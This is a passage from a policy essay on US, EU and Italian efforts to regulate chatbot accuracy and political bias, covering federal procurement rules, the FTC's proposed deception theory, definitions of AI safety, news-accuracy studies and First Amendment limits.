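If an agency needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, Vought suggests asking for the results of tests with paired political prompts and for details of any "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke biased answers. The agency can also ask which parts of the training took place abroad and what changes a reseller has made to the model. It should tailor its requests to the tool's purpose. Truth-seeking, for instance, probably matters more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

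A vendor can usually meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents, without revealing its model weights. This suits developers because a system prompt is easy to publish.

National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them as far as practicable. Under federal law, these include systems for intelligence work, weapons and military command, but not routine administration such as payroll. The requirements also don't apply when an agency uses a free open-source model, though the agency should check the model against the principles first.

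Enforcement begins with a complaint. If an agency finds that a model violates the principles, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, so one bad answer shouldn't end a contract. A vendor that refuses can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system. To support this, the memo directs agencies to designate the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. That designation may also expose a vendor that lies about its compliance to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages.

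Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write these requirements into their purchasing policies, including a way for employees to report answers that break the rules. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to older contracts before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

The memo's main weakness is that it sets no standard for passing. It doesn't specify how many factual errors are too many, or how large a difference between answers to left-wing and right-wing prompts amounts to bias. Two agencies could examine the same documents and reach opposite conclusions. The White House did ask the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive, and a rigid score would soon be out of date. But without a clear standard, a vendor that loses a contract will have good reason to suspect that the decision was political.

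### The FTC's theory of deception

The purchasing rules cover only what the government buys. A year after the White House advised being hesitant to regulate the private market, the FTC proposed to cover consumer chatbots through its statement on the "suppression of accuracy". Chairman Andrew Ferguson told the public that the agency wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

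Earlier FTC cases on AI mostly involved false claims about what a product could do, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. One of them concerned DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The new theory concerns what a developer has designed a chatbot to aim for. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies market their chatbots as tools that solve users' problems. The FTC cites lines from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Meet your thinking partner". It infers a promise that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
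2. Consumers believe the promise, so they reasonably expect truthful answers that serve their own goals. As evidence, the FTC cites a figure that users accept AI answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. PPC Land traces it to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic.
3. A company deliberately steers the answers toward some other goal and doesn't tell its users.
4. The difference matters to consumers, who may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on answers that are worse by design. The company has therefore probably deceived them, in violation of Section 5.

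The last step applies the FTC's long-standing test for deception, which asks whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The company's motive makes no difference. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists profit, public pressure, employees' politics and compliance with state law, including Colorado's, as motives the FTC would treat alike. The FTC also wouldn't have to weigh the harm to consumers against the benefits, as it must when it calls a practice unfair.

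The FTC generally does not treat honest errors such as hallucinations as deceptive, though a company could still deceive consumers by understating how often its chatbot makes them. The FTC also accepts that a chatbot has to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and that users sometimes want fiction. It does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

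A company can steer its chatbot's answers if it tells people clearly enough. According to the FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it prioritizes objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a single notice is not enough either if later advertising contradicts it. The further a chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be.

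The minimum-wage chatbot would presumably need only a notice beside its answer that studies finding job losses were left out. Most real cases would be harder. Arnold & Porter ask whether a company could simply state that its outputs comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law, and the proposal doesn't settle this.

The FTC voted 2 to 0 to publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version as of early December. Even a final version would have limited legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC would still have to persuade a court in an actual case.

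### What the FTC would have to prove

The first two steps of the FTC's argument are the weakest. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know about hidden objectives. But he argues that slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, or boasts that consumers don't take literally, and that the FTC can't combine several companies' slogans into one promise by the whole industry. When an advertisement doesn't plainly make a promise, the FTC's own 1983 policy calls for outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, that people understood it to make one.

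The 90 percent figure suggests that people rely on chatbots' answers, but it doesn't show what they think developers have trained chatbots to do. Someone who never checks an answer might still assume that the developer has made the chatbot cautious about medicine or polite about religion.

The FTC also offers little evidence that companies secretly distort facts. Sayyed found that it relied mainly on one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He suggests that the agency use its power to order companies to answer questions, so that it can find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether companies do secretly distort facts. Supporters of the proposal should want this too, since a documented example would make their case much stronger.

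He also objects that the FTC's examples all concern left-wing aims, and that it exempts some safety refusals without explaining why they aren't deceptive. He would apply the rule to any undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, if the agency can show that consumers expected otherwise and that the difference mattered to them. This would strengthen the case for regulation. The rule would then cover a chatbot with a secret conservative slant, and also one trained to play down criticism of its maker's products, which companies have a fairly obvious motive to do.

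### Falsehood, slant or concealment

Supporters tend to describe all these rules as protecting the truth, but falsehood, slant and concealment are different faults and call for different proof.

An examiner proves an answer false by comparing it with the facts, and the truth-seeking principle depends on this kind of check. The check works well for the date of a treaty but badly for advice about a marriage, where many answers are defensible. An agency also has to decide for itself what error rate it will accept.

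Detecting slant requires comparing many answers, because one lopsided reply may be chance. The first sentence of the neutrality principle seems to cover a model's slant, intended or not. An agency enforcing the principle would have to choose a test and defend the definition of balance it uses.

The neutrality principle's ban on intentional judgments that users can't readily discover is mostly about concealment, and so is the FTC's theory. Proof of concealment comes from training records, internal messages, advertisements and consumer surveys. The FTC would need to prove that a company steered its chatbot deliberately, but not why. This approach allows a chatbot that openly advertises its politics but not the minimum-wage chatbot.

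The persuasion experiments are a good reason to focus on concealment. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts, a rule against falsehood would leave much of their influence untouched. A rule against slant would cover more of it, but officials would have to decide what counts as balanced, which invites free-speech objections. A rule against concealment lets a company hold any views it likes as long as it discloses them.

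However, disclosure may protect people less than the FTC hopes. Participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and many changed their minds anyway. A label that says only that AI wrote a message does even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, nearly 95 percent of people who saw an AI label on a political message believed the label. The messages still moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference to that shift.

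A warning about bias seems to work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus of academic economists, under instructions not to fabricate evidence, so the warning made people resist answers that were probably right. If the FTC required every chatbot to carry a prominent notice about its leanings, chatbots would be more honest, but users might not be better informed, because they might become more skeptical of accurate answers as well as slanted ones.

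## The case for treating bias and falsehood as safety problems

The FTC's theory generally doesn't cover a chatbot's honest mistakes. But an honest mistake can hurt someone as badly as a deliberate falsehood, and people who define safety broadly want the law to deal with both. They think a government doesn't have to choose between preventing catastrophes and improving answers, because both protect people from harm by AI.

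In this camp's view, a chatbot that falsely calls a man a murderer creates a safety problem because the claim can ruin his life. The camp has no particular interest in political neutrality for its own sake, so a slight left or right lean on tax policy would count only if someone could show that it hurts people.

### Who changed the meaning of "safety"

Alondra Nelson blames the British government for narrowing the meaning of "safety". She told Albergotti that when Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in late 2023, it tried to confine the term to technical questions about future advanced systems. The American approach also covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, and she said these concerns had some support in both parties.

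She and the philosopher Seth Lazar had made a related complaint that July in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They noted that large AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They considered safety research's mostly technical agenda inadequate.

Nelson's history is a bit one-sided. Harding and Kirk-Giannini share her conclusion but find that people have used "AI safety" to mean future catastrophes for as long as the phrase has existed. They also cite an influential 2016 research agenda that defined the field by harmful accidents in general. Neither camp can really claim the original meaning, and doing so wouldn't settle much.

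Vice President Kamala Harris gave the broad definition official backing on November 1, 2023, the day before she was due at Britain's AI Safety Summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She also described a retiree who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each of these harms wasn't "existential" for the people involved, and then asked the same about a democracy whose citizens can't tell fact from fiction. She said governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". A White House official told reporters that the speech was meant to bring bias, discrimination and misinformation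 into the definition of AI safety, according to a pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2023).

Harris was right that a harm can ruin its victim's life without threatening anyone else. But her examples are less helpful for regulating chatbots, because an insurer's algorithm, a deepfake and a facial recognition system have little to do with what a chatbot tells its users. Each probably needs its own rule.

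Some critics on the left thought the broad definition would weaken reform. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argued that people who adopt the language of safety end up asking for audits, standards and reports, and lose the chance to challenge mass data collection or the declining power of workers. He compared this with the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to the account he follows, this modernized the police bureaucracy but did not reduce state violence.

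### The argument for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most careful case for defining AI safety as the effort to reduce every kind of harm from AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The way people define a field affects how much harm it prevents, because the definition influences which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult.
2. A good definition of AI safety should explain what the field's standard research has in common, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
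3. The broad definition explains the field best. A definition limited to future catastrophes leaves out much ordinary research on existing models. It also hides common causes, since a model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training text contained both. A definition limited to engineering leaves out theoretical work and proposals for laws.
4. The broad definition also reduces harm best. Researchers who choose projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent should do better than researchers who rule out some of those projects in advance.
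5. Researchers and policymakers should therefore adopt the broad definition.

They say AI companies shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams, and political discussions of AI safety should include experts on social harms as well as experts on catastrophes.

The third step is persuasive, at least about common causes. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is nearly true by definition, since a group that ranked projects by the harm they prevent could hardly improve by ignoring some of them. But real groups may not work like that. Funders and legislators often respond to whatever is in the news, and a narrow mandate can keep daily complaints from crowding out attention to rare disasters.

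Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it deserved to, but that its priority would have to be justified. They suspect it doesn't deserve priority, but this is a guess about the facts that their paper doesn't try to establish.

The argument is also mainly about how to organize research and choose advisers, so it implies less about legislation than it might seem to. Parts of the same field can be handled differently, as heart surgery and dermatology are in medicine. Someone could accept the broad definition of safety and still want California's SB 53 to cover only mass casualties and enormous losses.

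### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) compares the harms directly, using a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of harm. The project came from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, with funding from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the specialists completed all three.

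The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible on the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments carried on as they were:

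| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

In the survey, "false or misleading information" means falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk. So the experts considered ordinary chatbot errors, on average, almost as severe as dangerous capabilities. This is probably the best evidence for treating falsehood as a safety problem alongside bioweapons.

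However, the averages make the risks look more alike than they are. Each step on the scale counts as one point, although "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths. The experts put the chance of catastrophe 8.7 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. If each catastrophe killed exactly a million people, that difference alone would amount to 87,000 expected deaths. Many experts may have had political collapse in mind, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how someone who cares most about the worst outcomes could use the same table to argue for the narrow view.

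The survey offers more support for treating falsehood as a safety problem than for treating bias as one. When all the experts chose their three biggest concerns, 22.1 percent named disinformation and influence campaigns, slightly more than named dangerous capabilities. "Loss of consensus reality", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes as personalized misinformation that leaves people without a shared picture of the world, was named by 21.6 percent. Unfair discrimination was not in the top five for either severity or concern.

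The absolute probabilities are hard to believe. Even assuming sensible precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups than for others, at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. About a fifth of the 826 people the researchers invited through trackable channels took part. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, though the top five are too close together for their order to mean much.

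### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union has come closest to putting the broad view into law. Its AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. The risk can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble mentions chemical weapons and loss of control, but also harmful bias and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage for a risk to qualify.

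Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Act let the European Commission start fining companies a year later, up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but it offers companies a recognized way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

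- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or important decision-makers

The first three could appear in an American catastrophic-risk bill. The fourth covers large-scale persuasion but not everyday mistakes. An early draft of the code also listed large-scale discrimination, which the final version leaves for companies to consider among other possible risks to fundamental rights. So although the Act's definition is very broad, the code, which had to work as a checklist, puts catastrophes and mass manipulation first.

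Under the strictest rules of another law, the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their negative effects on elections and public debate. Guidelines from March 2024 recommend that when these services use generative AI to answer voters' questions, they draw on reliable sources, warn users about possible errors and direct them to official information. That May, before the European Parliament elections, the Commission suspected that invented answers and deepfakes in Microsoft's search engine Bing might mislead voters, and ordered the company to hand over documents about Bing's AI features.

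The law was written for platforms and search engines, so it is awkward to apply to chatbots. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly European users in 2025, enough for the Commission to apply the law's strictest rules to that feature. Conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web are harder to classify as search.

### The right to accurate personal data

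Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to imposing a legal duty of accuracy. It requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. This duty applies when a chatbot makes something up about a living person, but not when it gets the date of a treaty wrong.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. In April 2024 it told Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would have blocked other facts about the person too.

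In the second, much more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, and it mixed this with correct details about his children and his home town. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

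By the end of 2025 neither complaint had led to a published ruling, a poor result for anyone who hoped that a general duty of accuracy would give people like Holmen quick relief. Part of the difficulty is technical. A company can correct a customer database by changing one entry, but a language model has no entry for Holmen's criminal record. OpenAI can filter an answer, add a web search or retrain the model, but none of these guarantees that a false story won't return.

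Italy pursued DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, under consumer law instead. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer protection, opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false answers. It closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian, as the authority announced in January 2026. DeepSeek paid no fine, and the authority made no finding that it had broken the law. (A separate order from Italy's privacy regulator, which blocked the service in January 2025, concerned the handling of personal data.)

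Consumer law was faster but required less. Better warnings may make DeepSeek's users more careful, but they don't make its answers more accurate or help other people whom the answers defame. A taskforce of European data-protection authorities examining ChatGPT had already concluded in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable output is useful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy principle. An Italian company could therefore comply with consumer law by warning users that its chatbot makes mistakes and still violate data-protection law because of those mistakes.

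### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The most widely cited error rates come from an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about the news, such as whether Trump can run for a third term. Journalists then rated 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

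The EBU and BBC study found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the chatbot answers, and some kind of problem in 81 percent (Reuters, 2025). The EBU and BBC toolkit for developers defines a significant issue as anything that could materially mislead a user, including missing context or opinion presented as fact. The 45 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the answers were false, though it is often repeated that way. Major accuracy problems affected 20 percent (EBU, 2025). Poor sourcing, which can make an answer unfaithful to its sources without making it false, affected 31 percent and largely explains why Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers.

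Chatbots were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the test, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 percent to 37 percent since an earlier study that year. Later tests had even better results, though they measured different things. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, using 150 multiple-choice questions a day based on that day's BBC News reports in six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 got 95.0 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent, but these are averages, and accuracy was uneven.

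Gemini went from worst to best partly because the tests differ. A multiple-choice question supplies the right answer among the options and doesn't check whether the chatbot cites a source properly. Newer models presumably helped too. A true follow-up to the 2025 study would repeat the blind ratings on current chatbots, and the EBU doesn't seem to have one yet. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU still relied on the October 2025 results when it called for enforceable accountability on accuracy in July 2026.

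Chatbots have also become fairly good at resisting propaganda. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false foreign narratives to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that every chatbot caught the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Sourcing remains a weakness. A month later, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders had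 found chatbots using Russian state-run outlets under EU sanctions.

Chatbots can become more accurate and still give more people wrong answers if more people use them. The Reuters Institute found that 7 percent of online news consumers used AI assistants for news in 2025, and it put chatbot use for news at 10 percent in 2026. If each user asks the same number of questions, the error rate has to fall by 30 percent to keep the number of wrong answers constant.

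None of these tests measured harm, which the broad view is supposed to be about. False answers vary widely in the harm they do, from a wrong casualty figure in a news summary, which usually injures nobody, to a single wrong answer about a drug dose, which might kill someone. To show that falsehood is a safety problem on the scale the surveyed experts expect, researchers would have to trace what people did after getting false answers.

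### Whether a broad concept can set priorities

One objection is that if everything is a safety problem, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. Yudkowsky's request for separate names comes partly from this concern. The expert survey gives the objection some support, because the five leading risks scored within 0.05 points of one another. The researchers also didn't ask how well each remedy works or what it costs, so a regulator with money for one more project couldn't tell from the ranking where to spend it.

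Defenders of the broad view can answer that harms can all count as safety problems without falling under the same rule. Toys and nuclear reactors both have to be safe, but no government licenses toymakers the way it licenses reactor operators. Europe already treats different AI harms differently. It requires advance testing for a small number of powerful models, lets individuals demand the correction of false personal data, and uses consumer law to get clearer warnings. A government could rank these duties by how severe and how reversible each harm is. It would then put bioweapons first, for much the same reasons as people who define safety narrowly, and still give Holmen a way to complain.

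This answer works well where people agree about what the harm is. Courts have long judged defamation and discrimination, and a regulator can establish from public records that Holmen didn't kill his sons. But misinformation also includes claims about immigration or gender on which the evidence is mixed and people disagree about what a fair summary would be. A regulator would have no record to consult for those claims.

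## The case against government judging chatbot answers

When no public record can settle a dispute, a rule on accuracy or balance leaves an official to settle it. Some people on both the left and right think no official should have that power over chatbots, whichever party is in office. They accept that chatbots make mistakes and that some are slanted. But a person who distrusts one company's chatbot can use another, while a government that decides which answers are true can pressure every company at once.

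In July 2026, free-market think tanks, digital-rights groups and civil-rights organizations all asked the FTC to withdraw or limit its proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy." They disagree about the reasons, and about what the government should regulate instead.

### Opponents on the left and right

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state laws against AI bias interfere with developers' speech, but it applies the same argument to the FTC. Large groups of Americans want incompatible answers about guns, immigration and gender, so no chatbot can meet everyone's expectations, and the FTC would end up choosing whose expectations count. Cato also fears that safety measures could be treated as steering. Its example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which sends users who ask about certain dangerous topics to a less capable model. But the FTC has said it doesn't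 object to preventing cyberattacks, and it lets companies disclose what they are doing, which weakens the example. Cato instead proposes teaching the public how to check AI answers.

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in its *RSI comment on FTC Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) that the FTC confuses a state forcing an ideology on a chatbot, which restricts speech, with a company choosing one, which is speech. It would leave fraud to general law and have Congress replace the states' separate AI rules with a national framework. It also thinks users can learn about a chatbot's slant from published tests, much as they learn about a video game's politics from reviews. This is a bit optimistic, because a reviewer can play a whole game but nobody can read all of a chatbot's possible answers.

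In a joint filing, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that no unaltered, truthful version of a chatbot exists for the FTC to restore, because a model becomes useful only after developers have made many choices in post-training. A single statement can be accurate, but they think calling a whole language model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. Unlike Cato, they want new disclosure duties, including publication of the system prompt and a model card, which is a standard fact sheet similar to a nutrition label.

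In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the FTC can't override state AI laws with a policy statement, and that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying those laws. EPIC says little about free speech and belongs in this camp only because it rejects the FTC's plan. It wants the FTC to do more about discrimination, which it considers an unfair practice under Section 5, and cites the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers in particular. EPIC therefore accepts that officials should judge an AI system's results when they affect who gets a job or a home.

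*Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) combines the constitutional argument with EPIC's civil-rights aims. The FTC's examples of distortion include correcting for "historical injustices". Free Press, a progressive media-policy group, considers calling this distortion viewpoint discrimination, because the government would treat speech worse for the opinion it expresses. The group also accuses the FTC of "jawboning", or using threats to get companies to suppress speech that officials couldn't ban. It wants audits, transparency and laws against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intended them to.

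Free Press despises xAI's Grok, which in 2024 wrongly told users that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states and repeated this for more than a week. But Jindia and colleagues say the FTC shouldn't use its proposed policy against Grok either.

The groups would still disagree about almost any replacement. Cato thinks Colorado's new AI law forces companies to change protected expression, while Free Press considers such laws essential to civil rights. In the joint comment's more careful reading, the law covers tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, and excludes AI systems not intended for such uses. A state can regulate how a bank uses a model to reject borrowers without judging the model's answers about history.

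### What the Supreme Court said about "un-biasing" speech

The First Amendment prevents American governments from restricting speech, with limited exceptions, but it doesn't require private companies to be neutral. The most relevant Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas said it wanted to correct a slant against conservatives.

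The Court's majority said that platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts, much as newspaper editors do. Texas therefore couldn't justify its law by saying it wanted a better mix of views. The majority wrote that governments shouldn't decide the right balance of private opinion or try to "un-bias" speech.

Opponents of the FTC's proposal think this nearly decides the matter, but *Moody* leaves some doubt. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts without striking down either law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation to an AI tool. Her question is harder to answer for chatbots, since no employee has read or approved the sentences users see.

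Opponents usually answer that developers make expressive choices earlier, when they decide what a model learns and how it should behave. They also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full First Amendment protection even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. The analogy is good for post-training and the system prompt, but it fits less well when a chatbot invents a story that its developer never wanted anyone to hear.

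### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Character Technologies raised the video-game comparison in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking with the company's chatbots, including one that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots said.

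Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on May 21, 2025, in a lawsuit over a teen's death, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She left open the possibility that it could be. She also let the company being sued rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. A company might therefore be able to defend its chatbot through its users' rights even if the chatbot has none.

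According to midwesterncitizen in *When Chatbots Talk*, the case has since reportedly settled along with similar suits in several states, so no appeals court will review Conway's ruling. The question came up again in April 2026, when xAI sued over Colorado's original AI law. According to Cato, xAI argued that it had made an expressive choice by training Grok to seek "objective truth". Colorado replaced the law five weeks later, apparently before a court had ruled on that argument.

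Civil-liberties groups worry about what government could do if courts decided that chatbots' answers aren't speech. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for the *Garcia* case, warns that government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology gives the example of a government allowing only chatbots that recognize two genders. Another government could require the opposite. Courts will probably protect most chatbot answers, because people use them as they use books, to learn and argue about the same subjects, but *Garcia* shows that a judge may want more than that analogy.

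### When the government can punish a sales claim

The FTC doesn't need to settle whether chatbot answers are speech if it can limit itself to advertising. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which at its core only proposes a sale, and none to commercial speech that misleads people. A company that falsely says its chatbot has passed a medical exam can't defend the claim as an opinion.

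The difficulty comes when an advertisement makes a promise about the content of protected speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology-policy think tank, found some good precedents:

- In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised readers "scholarly impartiality" and freedom from political and religious bias. This was far more explicit than most chatbot slogans, but the FTC has never policed encyclopedias for objectivity.
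- In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Chairman Timothy Muris declined, because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself.
- In 1967 the FTC did act against Rodale Press, which advertised a book as a way to prevent most diseases. It judged the advertisements and left the truth of the book alone.
- In a later case against the publisher Agora Financial, a court declined to decide whether a book's diabetes advice was scientifically sound. It did find two misleading claims in the book's advertising.

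The FTC can therefore punish a false claim about a book or chatbot if it can check the claim without judging the ideas the book or chatbot expresses. Its earlier AI cases mostly fit this description. For example, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF approve of its action against Workado over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. An examiner can test such a tool on texts of known origin and count the errors.

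### Concealment or opinion

The FTC's best reply is that it wants to act against concealment. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the agency to argue that its policy targets misleading commercial statements and leaves editorial judgment alone.

This reply works in some cases. Suppose a company advertises that it never trains its chatbot to favor a party, and internal emails show that it did. The FTC could use them to prove the lie without deciding which party was right. Several critics concede similar cases. The joint comment accepts that deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. Szóka and colleagues accept that a product recommendation based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. But they go too far when they say the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself.

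But the FTC's proposal relies on a much vaguer promise, that chatbots aim for the "best output possible". Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to mention past housing discrimination whenever someone asks about differences in wealth between Black and white Americans. Its emails would show that it did this deliberately, but not whether the answers got worse, because some users would consider the addition necessary context and others a distraction. The FTC would have to decide what a good answer contains before it could say that the company had departed from one. The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

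The FTC could avoid this by acting only on specific claims a company makes about how it designed its chatbot. A company that secretly slanted its answers could then escape enforcement by keeping its advertising vague, but the FTC would bring cases that it could prove and that courts would probably accept.

Requiring disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem either. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. A system prompt probably qualifies, because the text already exists and a company can publish it without taking a position. A notice that a company puts equity ahead of accuracy is different, because it would make the company admit to a fault it may not believe it has. Requiring companies to publish system prompts would be constitutionally safer, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came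 from post-training.

### What consumers expect and who decides

A survey could provide the outside evidence of consumers' expectations that Sayyed asks for. Researchers could show one group a company's real advertisement and another group a version without the disputed claim, then ask both what the company promises its chatbot will do. They would need a separate survey for each company because users could reasonably expect different things from different chatbots. xAI advertises "unfiltered answers" from Grok, while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

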